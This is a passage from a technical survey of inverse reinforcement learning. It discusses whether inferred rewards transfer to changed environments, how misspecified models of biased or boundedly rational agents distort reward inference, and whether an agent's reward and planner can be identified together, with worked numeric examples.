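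The fleet results are more useful, although they come from only two runs. CCP's regret was small at first, but became about nine times larger when the dynamics changed and 38 times larger when an action was penalised. This may be because CCP underestimated the cost of running high-mileage buses. If x is a bus's total mileage on a scale from 0 to 2.5, the true running cost is x + 0.5x², and CCP's average estimate was 1.296x + 0.205x². At x = 1, both formulas give 1.50. At x = 2.5, the true cost is 5.63 and the estimate is 4.52. Operators usually replace the components well before that point, so the data contain few cases that would reveal the error. If replacement becomes more expensive, buses run to higher mileages, where the estimate is too low.

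In a related simulation, econirl's *Abstract MDP 4* (2026), the true reward depends on the product of two features of the situation, but the methods receive only the two features themselves. The developers describe a small error in behaviour before the environment changes and a larger one afterwards.

*Gridworld navigation*, from econirl, reports no transfer results for a third problem, and the reason it gives is mistaken. The reward in that problem combines a penalty per step, a bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty for distance from the goal. *Gridworld navigation* argues that the step and distance penalties can't affect choices because they are the same for every action in a given cell. But choices also depend on where each move leads, which is how the corridor robot's choices reveal the charger even though its reward depends only on the cell. The distance penalty affects which route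 is best, so in principle the choices reveal it. Shaping does leave one combination of the step penalty and the goal bonus undetermined.

### What one environment can't show

Better data and exact policies would fix most, but not all, of the failures described so far. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward inferred in one environment can't be guaranteed to work under arbitrary new dynamics, even with unlimited data and the correct behaviour model.

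A recovered reward that depends on where the agent lands can be badly wrong after the environment changes. On a slippery floor where half the steps succeed, a reward of 10 for success and −10 for failure averages 0, so the data can't distinguish it from a true reward of 0 for both. If the floor dries and 60% of steps succeed, the average rises to 2 and the step looks attractive. If the floor gets more slippery and only 40% succeed, the average falls to −2.

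More generally, suppose a change alters the outcome probabilities of every action. Then for any wrong reward, such as the true reward with its sign flipped, there is a third reward that gives each action the same average as the true reward under the old probabilities and the same average as the wrong one under the new probabilities. This third reward exists because it has to satisfy only two equations for each action, and there are at least two unknowns, the rewards for the action's possible outcomes. An agent retrained on it could do as badly as possible in the new environment, even though the reward fitted all the original data perfectly.

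When the environment changes only slightly, this happens only if the rewards are extreme. If the success rate goes from 50% to 51%, the rewards have to be 50 and −50 to move the average by 1. Limiting the size of the reward gives some protection against small changes. A reward that depends only on the state and action avoids the problem entirely, because its average doesn't depend on the outcome. Shaping remains a problem for such rewards, as in the swapped-controls example.

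Observing the agent in a second environment can remove the shaping ambiguity. The rank test of Rolland and colleagues determines whether two environments are enough, but it assumes that the experimenter knows the agent's policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how different the environments must be when the experimenter has only demonstrations, and they measure that difference by angles.

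In the corridor, a reward for each cell and move is a point in a six-dimensional space. The changes to the reward that don't affect behaviour form a three-dimensional subspace. A second environment has its own subspace. If the two subspaces share only the constants, observing both environments determines the reward up to a constant. But if they are nearly parallel, a large change to the reward can lie close to both, so small errors in the two estimates can produce a large error in the combined one.

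The smallest angle between the slices (ignoring constants) is 57° when one environment has normal controls and the other has swapped controls. It is only 5° if the second environment's controls instead send the robot the wrong way 10% of the time. Both pairs of environments pass the rank test. If each environment determines the reward to within an error ε, apart from changes that don't affect behaviour there, the combined error can be up to 2.1ε for the first pair and 23ε for the second.

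A reward inferred in one environment is likely to work in a similar one without further data, so an experimenter can often reuse it for a slightly different corridor. But inferring a reward that works everywhere requires observations from environments that differ a lot.

### Averaging the rewards that fit

If the agent can't be observed in any other environment, one option is to choose sensibly among the rewards that fit. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, use the centroid, which is the average of a set of rewards. This makes sense because a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so the policy that is best for the average reward also has the highest average return across the set.

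The result depends on which rewards are in the set. In the earlier example, the agent makes one choice, where "right" leads to G and "left" leads to L. We assume that it always goes right and that all rewards lie between −1 and 1.

- If rewards depend on the action, every reward that fits gives "right" at least as much as "left". The average favours "right", and after someone swaps the destinations, the agent goes to L.
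- If rewards depend on the destination, the average favours G, and the agent finds it after the swap.
- If rewards can depend on both, the data don't constrain the reward for going right and reaching L, or for going left and reaching G. Both average to zero, and the agent has no preference.

Averaging protects against an unlucky pick from the set, but the assumption about what the reward depends on still decides where the agent goes.

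A method can also aim for one particular new environment instead of all of them. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao et al., 2026) uses a "coupled minimax" approach and proves guarantees for a finite amount of data from one source environment and a given target. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026), these guarantees require the source data to cover the situations that matter in the target. The maze with a moved wall would probably fail that condition, since the demonstrator always went around on the left and the new route is on the right.

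### Choosing where to observe the agent

In each round, Villin and colleagues' method selects an environment from a fixed list, all with the same true reward but different dynamics, and receives new demonstrations from a soft-optimal agent there. The goal is to find a reward whose worst regret across the list is as low as possible, using few demonstrations. This makes sense when changing the environment is easier than collecting demonstrations. In a driving simulator, for example, changing the road surface takes a moment, but each demonstration needs a skilled driver.

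To choose informative environments, Villin and colleagues measure how strongly the agent's behaviour in each one would respond to a small change in the reward. In the single-choice example with β = 1, the information about the difference between the two rewards is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of going right. It is 0.25 when the agent is equally likely to go either way, 0.197 when it goes right 73.1% of the time, and 0.0099 when it goes right 99% of the time. An environment gives no information about reward changes that amount to shaping in that environment.

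The method then works in two phases:

1. It goes through the environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward.
2. It uses that estimate to calculate which environment would add the most information to what it already has, observes the agent there, updates the estimate and repeats.

The second step is justified because an error in the reward harms a policy in an environment only if behaviour there is sensitive to the error, and that sensitivity also makes the environment informative. The environment where there is most left to learn about the reward is therefore also the one where the current reward could fail worst.

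Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first phase, the worst regret falls roughly in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the environments can reveal, not on how many environments are listed. Their guarantee for visiting the environments in turn weakens with each one added, because most visits may go to environments that reveal nothing new about the reward. In an environment outside the list, any aspect of the reward that no listed environment reveals adds an error that more demonstrations can't reduce.

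They tested the method on random problems with 20 states and five actions, using lists of ten environments. In "uniformly diverse" lists, rewards transferred poorly between every pair of environments. In "arbitrarily diverse" lists, some pairs were similar and others very different, as measured by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's angles. The closest competitor was a method by Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), which looks for environments where the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst. Other methods used observations of the agent in only one environment, or copied its behaviour. RIME, one of the methods that copied behaviour, learns a single policy from demonstrations in several environments.

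The table shows the worst regret in 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Uniformly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without the first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with both phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Buening and colleagues' method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
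| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME | 4.91 | 24.47 |

Active choice helped most when some environments were more alike than others. It concentrated on environments that were representative of many others, plus the most isolated one. When all the environments were about equally different, it chose them almost equally often, and taking turns did nearly as well.

The results in the single-environment rows weaken the usual argument for IRL. A policy copied with behavioural cloning did better in new environments than policies trained on a reward recovered from the same kind of data. The recovered reward was more useful than the cloned policy only when the data included the agent's behaviour under several different dynamics.

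In a second test, the agent moved around mazes of 49 cells with three goals, and the list contained 100 random layouts. Without the first phase, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the regret that taking turns reached with 100. The method often chose mazes in which walls cut the agent off from every goal. Such mazes can still be informative because a soft-optimal agent wanders at random in them, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward.

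Skipping the first phase worked better in practice, although the proofs depend on it. Villin and colleagues suggest that active choice may cover the unexplored parts of the reward by itself early on. They have tested the method only on small problems whose policies can be computed exactly, and the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It also needs the correct β. If the assumed β is wrong or the agent is suboptimal in some other way, the guarantees hold only with an added error proportional to how suboptimal the agent is.

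## What goes wrong when the agent is less rational than the method assumes?

Most inference methods assume that the agent is optimal, or that its mistakes are random and become rarer the more reward they lose. People also make systematic mistakes, such as overestimating their luck or ignoring anything more than a few steps ahead. A method that doesn't allow for these can infer an unusual goal when the agent only planned badly. Researchers call it misspecification when the behaviour model doesn't match the agent.

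A known-reward test can measure the damage, because the experimenter chooses both the agent's reward and its bias.

### Building an irrational agent

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, build biased agents by changing one part of value iteration, a standard way to compute an optimal policy. Value iteration starts with a guess at the value of each state and repeats the update

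V(s) ← max_a Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

until the values settle. A rational agent then takes the action with the highest value.

An optimistic agent replaces the true transition probabilities P with

P_ω(s′|s,a) ∝ P(s′|s,a) exp(ω[R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]),

which makes good outcomes seem more likely than they are. Suppose a step has an even chance of leading to an outcome worth 1 or an outcome worth 0. With ω = 1, the agent believes it has a 73% chance of the good outcome, and with ω = 3.16 it believes it has a 96% chance. A negative ω produces a pessimist.

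An agent that discounts hyperbolically uses the update

V(s) ← max_a Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + V(s′)] / [1 + kV(s′)].

With k = 1, a reward of 10 is worth 5 to this agent when it is one step away, 3.3 when it is two steps away and 2.5 when it is three steps away. An ordinary discount factor of 0.5 would give 5, 2.5 and 1.25. The hyperbolic agent is very impatient about the first step of delay but fairly patient about later ones.

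Chan and colleagues make several other changes of this kind:

| Bias | Change to the update |
|---|---|
| Noise (Boltzmann) | A weighted average over actions replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | The agent raises each probability to the power n and rescales, so a large n makes the likeliest outcome seem certain |
| Loss aversion | Rewards grow only logarithmically, and losses count c times as much as gains |
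| Peak-seeking | The agent cares about the largest single reward on its path instead of the sum |
| Short sight | The agent uses a lower discount factor, or stops after h updates and ignores anything further away |

### When the method knows the bias

Chan and colleagues first tested these agents in 20 random MDPs with 10 states and two actions. Three states gave a reward, and each of these rewards could take four values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The researchers gave the method the agent's exact bias and up to 30 steps of its behavior, and the method calculated the probability of each reward function by Bayes' rule. The score was the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function. Giving all 64 reward functions equal probability would score 4.16 (the logarithm of 64), and giving the true one a probability of 1 would score 0.

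With enough data, every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. At 30 steps, the best was optimism with ω = 3.16, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise with β = 10. Setting n = 0.1 produces the opposite of an illusion of control, because it makes a 90% chance seem like 55%. Chan and colleagues picked the best setting for each bias after seeing the results, and many other settings made inference harder, so the test shows only that a bias can help.

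Noise can help because, as with the corridor robot, an observer can learn from the agent's mistakes how much better the best action is. In an example from the paper's proofs, one action gives no reward and the other gives a reward of θ, a whole number of at least 1. A rational agent always takes the rewarded action, so an observer learns nothing more about θ from its behaviour. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if θ is 2 and 95% if θ is 3. With unlimited data, an observer who knows β can work out θ exactly.

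Systematic biases help in a different way, by making the agent respond to differences that a rational agent would ignore. Chan and colleagues show this in a 5 × 5 grid with slippery ice, a hole with a reward of −10, and two reward cells worth between 0 and 4. If the distant reward is worth 4, the rational agent always detours around the hole to reach it, whether the nearby reward is worth 0 or 1. An agent that plans only five steps ahead heads for the nearby reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so an observer can tell the two cases apart from its route.

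The same effect appeared in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge between two slower cars. The true reward included a penalty for deviating from a target speed, with four possible weights. The car planned a few steps ahead, took the first step, then planned again. The table shows the log loss of a Bayesian method, which would be 1.386 if the method learned nothing. The other two columns show results for a maximum likelihood method: the cosine similarity between the recovered and true weights, and the return earned by optimising the recovered reward, where 1 is optimal.

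| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Cosine similarity | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

When the car planned seven steps ahead, it merged in much the same way under all four weights on speed, so its behavior gave the Bayesian method almost no information about the weight. When it planned three or five steps ahead, it left the road to overtake the car in front if the weight was large enough. The log losses suggest that two of the four weights led to overtaking at three steps and only one did at five. A two-two split would reduce the log loss by 0.693, and the actual reduction at three steps was 0.696. A one-three split would reduce it by 0.562, which matches the reduction at five steps.

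The cosine similarities need more caution because Chan and colleagues started the maximum likelihood search at the true weights to avoid poor local solutions. This makes the 0.999 less impressive. The 0.350 is more informative, since the search moved away from the true weights.

### When the method assumes the wrong bias

All these methods modelled the agent's bias correctly. When Chan and colleagues instead had the method assume Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, the results worsened by much more than they differed between any two correctly modelled biases. They were often worse than making no inference. This is possible because log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. In the random MDPs, a method that gives the true reward a probability of 0.1% has a loss of 6.9, compared with 4.16 for a method that ignores the data.

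Suppose the reward at the top of the icy grid is worth 4 and the one at the bottom is worth 1. The short-sighted agent plans at most four steps ahead, so it notices only the bottom reward and goes there. The method can't represent an agent that hasn't noticed the larger reward. It assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational, and such an agent would take that route only if the bottom reward was not much smaller than the top one. The method therefore infers that the two rewards are close in value.

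More data makes the method more confident in this error. Given two actions whose values differ by one unit, an agent with β = 10 chooses the worse one less than once in 20,000 times. After a short-sighted agent has made this mistake several times, the method practically rules out the true reward.

A roughly correct behaviour model is much better than a wrong one. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength gave a lower loss than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Modelling a fixed planning horizon as a low discount factor, or the reverse, also worked better than ignoring the agent's short-term planning. However, getting better results from a biased agent than from a rational one required a precise model of the bias.

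### How small an error matters

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how accurate the behaviour model has to be. They measure its error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) over the agent's actions, where p is the true probability of an action and q is its probability under the model. The divergence is 0 if the model is exactly right.

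In the worst case, even a tiny difference between the agent and the assumed behaviour model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For any task with continuous actions, any behaviour model and any set of recordings, Hong and colleagues construct an agent that is as close to the model as one likes, yet the squared error in the recovered reward's parameters is more than half the largest possible.

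In one example, the agent picks a number a between 0 and 1 and earns a^θ (1 − a)^(1−θ). It should prefer numbers near 0 if θ is close to 0 and numbers near 1 if θ is close to 1. The method assumes Boltzmann rationality, which is correct unless θ is below 0.001. In that case, the agent is a billion times more drawn to numbers in a tiny interval next to 1. From a single choice, a = 1, the method infers that θ is close to 1 when it is close to 0.

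Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the example is contrived. The interval has to be extremely narrow to keep the divergence small, and that also makes the misleading choice rare. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the agent picks a number from it about three times in 10,000.

Under a further condition, they prove that the error stays bounded:

E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence),

where θ̂ and θ are the parameters of the recovered and true rewards. The condition is that the log-probability of every action, as a function of these parameters, curves downward everywhere at a rate of at least c. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again.

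With unlimited data, the method chooses the parameters that minimise the average of −log q. At the true parameters, this average exceeds the lowest value any model could reach by exactly the KL divergence. Because of the curvature, it also exceeds the average at the chosen parameters by at least (c/2)d², where d is the distance between the chosen and true parameters. Therefore (c/2)d² can't exceed the divergence. This limits the squared error, so halving the maximum error the bound allows requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

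The condition can fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid in which moving up from the centre is best if a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They also bound the divergence for particular biases. If the method assumes a discount factor γ̃ and the agent uses γ\*, the divergence is at most

2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ\*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)],

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. For five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500. A model that gave all five actions equal probability would have a divergence of at most 1.6, so the bound says nothing useful here.

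The simulations are more reassuring. In three small gridworlds, the agent could head for a goal worth 3 or a nearer cell worth 1, and 30% of its moves went astray. Some agents underestimated this risk and others discounted the future too heavily. The method estimated the goal's value while assuming the agent had neither bias. Its error grew steadily with the divergence, and there was no sign that a small divergence could cause a large error.

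Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The method inferred the pad's location from the behaviour of agents that misjudged how strongly the engines pushed or hadn't finished training. In another test, they trained a network to imitate 10 human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The estimated position of the pad became more accurate as the researchers moved the method's behaviour model from near-optimal play toward this imitation.

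In all these tests, the method had to infer only one number within a known range, so it faced few of the ambiguities that arise when inferring a full reward function.

### What each behaviour model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, place no such limits on the reward and assume unlimited data. They ask which errors in the behaviour model still allow the method to recover a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. They also apply a stricter test, which requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

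| Assumed behaviour | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Only if the model is exactly right and the agent sometimes takes every best action | Not guaranteed even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | If the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only if nothing but β is wrong |
| Soft-optimal | For some errors, but they have no simple description | Only if nothing but the weight on randomness is wrong |

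The Boltzmann model tolerates the agent's mistakes best of the three. Suppose the corridor robot moves right 60% of the time from every cell, however much reward it would lose by moving left. A method that assumes β = 1 infers that moving left loses 0.41 in every cell, when the true losses are 0.81, 1.71 and 0.90. It still correctly identifies moving right as the best action.

Many biases violate even the looser requirement that the agent's favourite action be the best one. The short-sighted agent often fails to meet it, as does the soft-optimal traveller who prefers the direct train, so a method that assumes Boltzmann rationality can get this traveller's reward wrong.

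None of the three models is robust to errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. Potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only if it uses the right discount factor. Suppose the corridor robot uses 0.9 but the method assumes 0.91. The recovered reward may then include an added term, 0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s), because this term doesn't change the behaviour the method predicts. For a robot that uses 0.9, the term is ordinary shaping plus an extra reward of 0.01Φ(s′). If Φ is 1,000 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere, the robot gets an extra 10 every time it arrives in cell 1 or stays there by pushing against the wall. This is ten times the charger's reward, so a robot retrained with its original discount factor heads the wrong way. Errors in the transition probabilities cause similar problems, as in the slippery-floor example.

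Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a nearly correct discount factor might not give a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they expected. They compare rewards using a STARC distance, scaled so that unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart and opposite ones are 1 apart. However small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, no method based on these models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one.

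They also prove that a tiny error in the observed policy can have an even larger effect. Suppose the charger gives a reward of only 0.001. At β = 1, the robot moves right from cell 2 50.04% of the time. If the charger instead gives a reward of −0.001, the robot moves right 49.98% of the time. The two rewards are opposites, but telling them apart with any confidence would take over half a million visits to cell 2. Requiring the reward to have a certain overall size doesn't solve the problem, since shaping can make a reward larger without affecting behaviour.

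This appears to contradict Hong and colleagues, whose theorem bounds the reward error when the discount factor is slightly wrong. But they assume that only one reward fits the data, and their tests leave only one number unknown, which excludes shaping. Skalse and Abate call that assumption unrealistic and object to measuring error by the plain distance between rewards. Their own results describe the worst case, where a single badly chosen pair of rewards can invalidate a guarantee. They note that restricting the possible rewards might exclude such pairs, as long as the true reward is still allowed.

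### Assuming a shorter horizon on purpose

A wrong discount factor can sometimes improve the results. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) tested this with optimal agents whose true discount factor γ₀ was 0.99. They assumed a lower value, γ̂, both to infer the reward and to train a policy on it, then counted the states in which this policy chose a different action from the agent.

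They explain the effect as a trade-off between two errors. With N observed choices, S states and rewards between 0 and R_max, the loss of true value is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

[2R_max/(1 − γ̂)²] √[log(S|Π|/2δ) / 2N] + R_max(γ₀ − γ̂) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)].

The first term represents overfitting. |Π| is the number of policies that the method can produce. Xu and colleagues prove that |Π| grows with γ̂, so a method that plans further ahead has more ways to fit a few observations by chance. The second term is the error from planning with the wrong discount factor, which shrinks to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀.

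The formula is more useful as an intuition than as a guarantee. With 100 states, 100 observed choices, R_max = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is above 99 for every γ̂, while no policy can lose more than 100. The claim that |Π| grows also depends on restricting the possible rewards. If the reward can be any function of state and action, a reward of 1 for the actions a policy takes and 0 for all others makes that policy optimal at any discount factor.

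The main evidence comes from experiments in which Xu and colleagues ran Ng and Russell's linear programming method and maximum entropy IRL on four kinds of grid task, with 10 environments of each kind. Among the grids with rewards only at goal cells, the largest had 225 states and six goals. For both methods and every amount of data, the best assumed discount factor was below 0.99.

With very few observations, a fairly high discount factor worked best because the method had to predict what the agent would do in states missing from the data. The best value fell with moderate amounts of data, when overfitting became the main concern, and rose again as more data reduced that risk.

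Finding a good discount factor doesn't require knowing the true one. Xu and colleagues tried 20 values, using 80% of the observations to infer a reward and the other 20% to check the resulting policy. The values chosen this way did almost as well as those chosen with access to the agent's action in every state, and better than the true discount factor.

These results don't conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorem, because Xu and colleagues kept each recovered reward together with the discount factor used to infer it, and they tested only behaviour in the original environment. They didn't measure whether the recovered reward was closer to the true one, and a short horizon could easily move it further away. In the extreme case of γ̂ = 0, a reward explains the robot that always moves right only if moving right gives the highest immediate reward in every cell. A policy trained on that reward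 would match the robot perfectly, but the reward would contain no information about the charger.

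## Can an agent's limitations be inferred together with its reward?

Since assuming the wrong bias can produce the wrong reward, an obvious remedy is to infer the bias too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't settle both, however much of it there is. They describe an agent as a pair, made up of a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, and many pairs lead to the same one. For a corridor robot that always moves right, the pair could be any of these:

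- a rational planner and a reward of 1 at the charger
- an anti-rational planner, which always picks the worst action, and a reward of −1 at the charger
- a planner that considers only the immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for every move to the right
- a fixed habit of moving right, and any reward whatsoever

Because of the robot's fixed habit, an observer can't rule out any reward function. Whatever policy someone chooses on the robot's behalf, there is a reward function under which the policy's regret is at least half the largest possible.

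Watching an agent in several environments can narrow down its reward if the agent is known to be rational, but it can't distinguish a rational robot from an anti-rational one with the opposite reward. Changing the sign of both the planner and the reward leaves the robot's behavior the same in every environment, so the two robots always go to the same places.

### Simplicity doesn't pick the right pair

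A common way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A program that outputs a pair needs only a short addition to output the policy, since it can run the planner on the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
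2. A program that outputs the policy needs only a short addition to output the fixed-habit pair: "ignore the reward and do this". The pair that considers only immediate reward is just as easy to build. Both are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Two minus signs turn the true pair into its anti-rational twin, so these two are about equally simple.

For humans, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true pair is much more complex than the fixed habit. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a shopper must specify how much of each price is due to this bias and how much to taste, and the policy doesn't determine that. They offer this part as a conjecture, supported by the long history of failed attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality.

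An artificial agent's true planner and reward can be very simple, such as value iteration plus "the charger is in cell 3". Even then, simplicity doesn't clearly favour them over the explanation that the agent follows a fixed habit. The shortest program for the habit might compute the policy with that same planner and reward, then label the result a habit. The two programs would differ by a few instructions, and which is shorter can depend on the programming language.

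Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, and that observation can't supply them. An experimenter who built the agent already knows its planner and reward, and can test which assumptions lead to the correct pair.

### Rationality, reward and belief

The same problem arises with only two options. Suppose an agent chooses option A over option B 73.1% of the time. This fits β = 1 with a reward gap of 1 (A's reward minus B's), but it also fits β = 10 with a gap of 0.1, because the Boltzmann formula depends only on the product of β and the gap. If β can be negative, it also fits β = −1 with a gap of −1, which describes an agent that tends to choose the option it likes less.

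Confusing a gap of 1 with a gap of 0.1 often does no harm, since only the scale is wrong, but it matters when β varies between situations. Suppose the agent faces another choice and picks the better option 95.3% of the time. The second gap is three times as large as the first if β is the same in both cases, but the gaps could be equal if the agent was just more careful the second time.

Rawat and Rust show that allowing for false beliefs adds many more unknowns. The corridor robot's policy was already not enough to determine its six rewards. If the observer also doesn't know the robot's discount factor or the 12 probabilities that describe where it thinks its moves lead, there are 13 more unknowns. Economists usually eliminate the 12 unknown probabilities by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities.

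An agent's beliefs can also be inferred when its reward is known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that set the reward at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances.

### Learning the planner with a neural network

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data. They used a value iteration network, which takes a grid and a reward and outputs a policy, using layers that imitate the steps of value iteration. The method can adjust the network's weights to fit an agent's way of planning, or hold the weights fixed and adjust the reward until the output matches the observed policy.

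The experiments used simulated agents in random 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that had a positive or negative reward. One agent was optimal and one was short-sighted. Another was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and a fourth was underconfident. The remaining two discounted hyperbolically. One of them gave in to small rewards along the way, and the other took detours to avoid the temptation. Each of the six agents also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann formula.

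In one version of the method, Shah and colleagues supplied the true rewards for 7,000 policies. The network learned the agent's planner from these, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000 policies. The other version used no known rewards and assumed the agent was close to optimal. It first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 observed policies. Both versions assumed the agent planned the same way in every grid.

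The table shows how much true reward a perfect planner would earn using the recovered rewards, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over the six agents in each group.

| Method | Agents without noise | Agents with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87 | 92 |
| Learned planner, no rewards known | 87 | 86 |
| Same network, fixed as an optimal planner | 87 | 47 |
| Same network, fixed as a Boltzmann planner | 75 | 85 |
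| Exact planner, assumed nearly optimal | 96 | 48 |
| Learned planner, no rewards known and no optimal starting point | 3 | 3 |

Without known rewards, learning the planner was no better than choosing the correct one of the two standard assumptions, but it didn't require knowing which one was correct. Known rewards helped most with the noisy hyperbolic discounters, raising the score from about 76% to almost 99%.

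The exact planner scored 96%, so the network itself was a large source of error. Shah and colleagues conclude that this error outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. That is true for the agents without noise, even the biased ones, but the exact planner did badly on most of the noisy agents because it modeled them as making far fewer mistakes than they did.

The scores are also a lenient test. Shah and colleagues point out that a planner that knows where the best square is can earn nearly the maximum by going there and staying. A method could therefore get the other six squares wrong and still score well.

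The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. When the network didn't start as an optimal planner, the recovered rewards were almost worthless, yet its predictions were the best of any version. After Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it correctly predicted 63–73% of the noise-free agents' actions, compared with 56–64% for the version that started as an optimal planner. Good predictions, even in new surroundings, therefore don't show that a method has found the right planner and reward.

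The reward of an agent nobody built is usually unknown. It may be reasonable to assume that an animal or a person is close to optimal at a task they have practised for years, but their behaviour can't confirm this, because an anti-rational agent with the opposite reward would behave the same way.

### Fitting β on tasks with known rewards

A less ambitious approach is to keep the Boltzmann model and learn only β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) does this with calibration tasks, in which the agent pursues a reward the experimenter knows. If one option is worth 1 more than the other and the agent picks it 73.1% of the time, β must be 1. As long as β stays the same, knowing it also fixes the scale of the reward in later tasks.

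In the simulations, agents moved around small grids whose rewards depended on the colours of the cells. The method set β using five demonstrations for each of four known rewards, then inferred a hidden reward from five more demonstrations. For Boltzmann-rational agents, this worked about as well as using the true β. It worked much better than the common default of β = 1 when the agents were very noisy.

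Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If an agent makes a mistake that costs 1 unit of reward, a method that assumes β = 1 gives this choice a probability of 27% under the true reward, while one that assumes β = 5 gives it 0.7%. The second method therefore rejects the true reward after far fewer mistakes. If the agent never makes mistakes, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones at any β, so a low estimate mainly makes the result less certain.

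Ghosal and colleagues then simulated agents with systematic biases and compared the fitted Boltzmann model with an exact model of each bias. Fitting β reduced regret for short-sighted and peak-seeking agents but not for optimistic ones. Even where it helped, a large gap often remained between the fitted model and the exact one.

They traced part of the difference to how well β carried over between tasks. For short-sighted agents, the best-fitting β was similar across rewards, so a value from the calibration tasks still worked later. For optimists, it varied with the reward. This makes sense because an optimist's mistakes depend on where the risks are, so one may look careful in a safe task and reckless in a dangerous one.

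A good fit wasn't enough to identify the reward either. Short-sighted agents with a discount factor of 0.1 matched the Boltzmann model closely and β barely varied, but many different rewards explained their behaviour about equally well. For the most extreme optimists, no reward made the Boltzmann model fit.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, using each person's behaviour on four known rewards to set β for a fifth. This improved inference from demonstrations, which were difficult because the controls were slippery. It made little difference when people only had to say which of two paths was better, because they rarely made mistakes.

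The approach works only if the observer can give the agent a goal. People can agree to play for points, though Ghosal and colleagues say that how to obtain β in practice is still an open question. Getting an animal to adopt an arbitrary reward is harder, and training a neural network on a calibration reward could change the agent the observer wants to understand.

### Inferring how far an agent searches

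The Boltzmann formula uses the true value of each action, however hard that value is to work out. Suppose an agent prefers an orange exit to a blue one. It heads for the orange exit in an easy maze, and for the blue one in a maze where the path to the orange exit is just as long but harder to find. A model of an agent with limited search can explain the switch, but a Boltzmann model can't, because the exits are worth the same in both mazes.

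*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) infers an agent's rewards along with its budget, the number of steps it looks ahead. The method adds up the probability of each observed action over all possible budgets. This takes little computation if the agent uses an "anytime" algorithm, which can stop at any point and give an answer. A search 20 steps deep passes through every shallower depth, so one run covers all 20 budgets.

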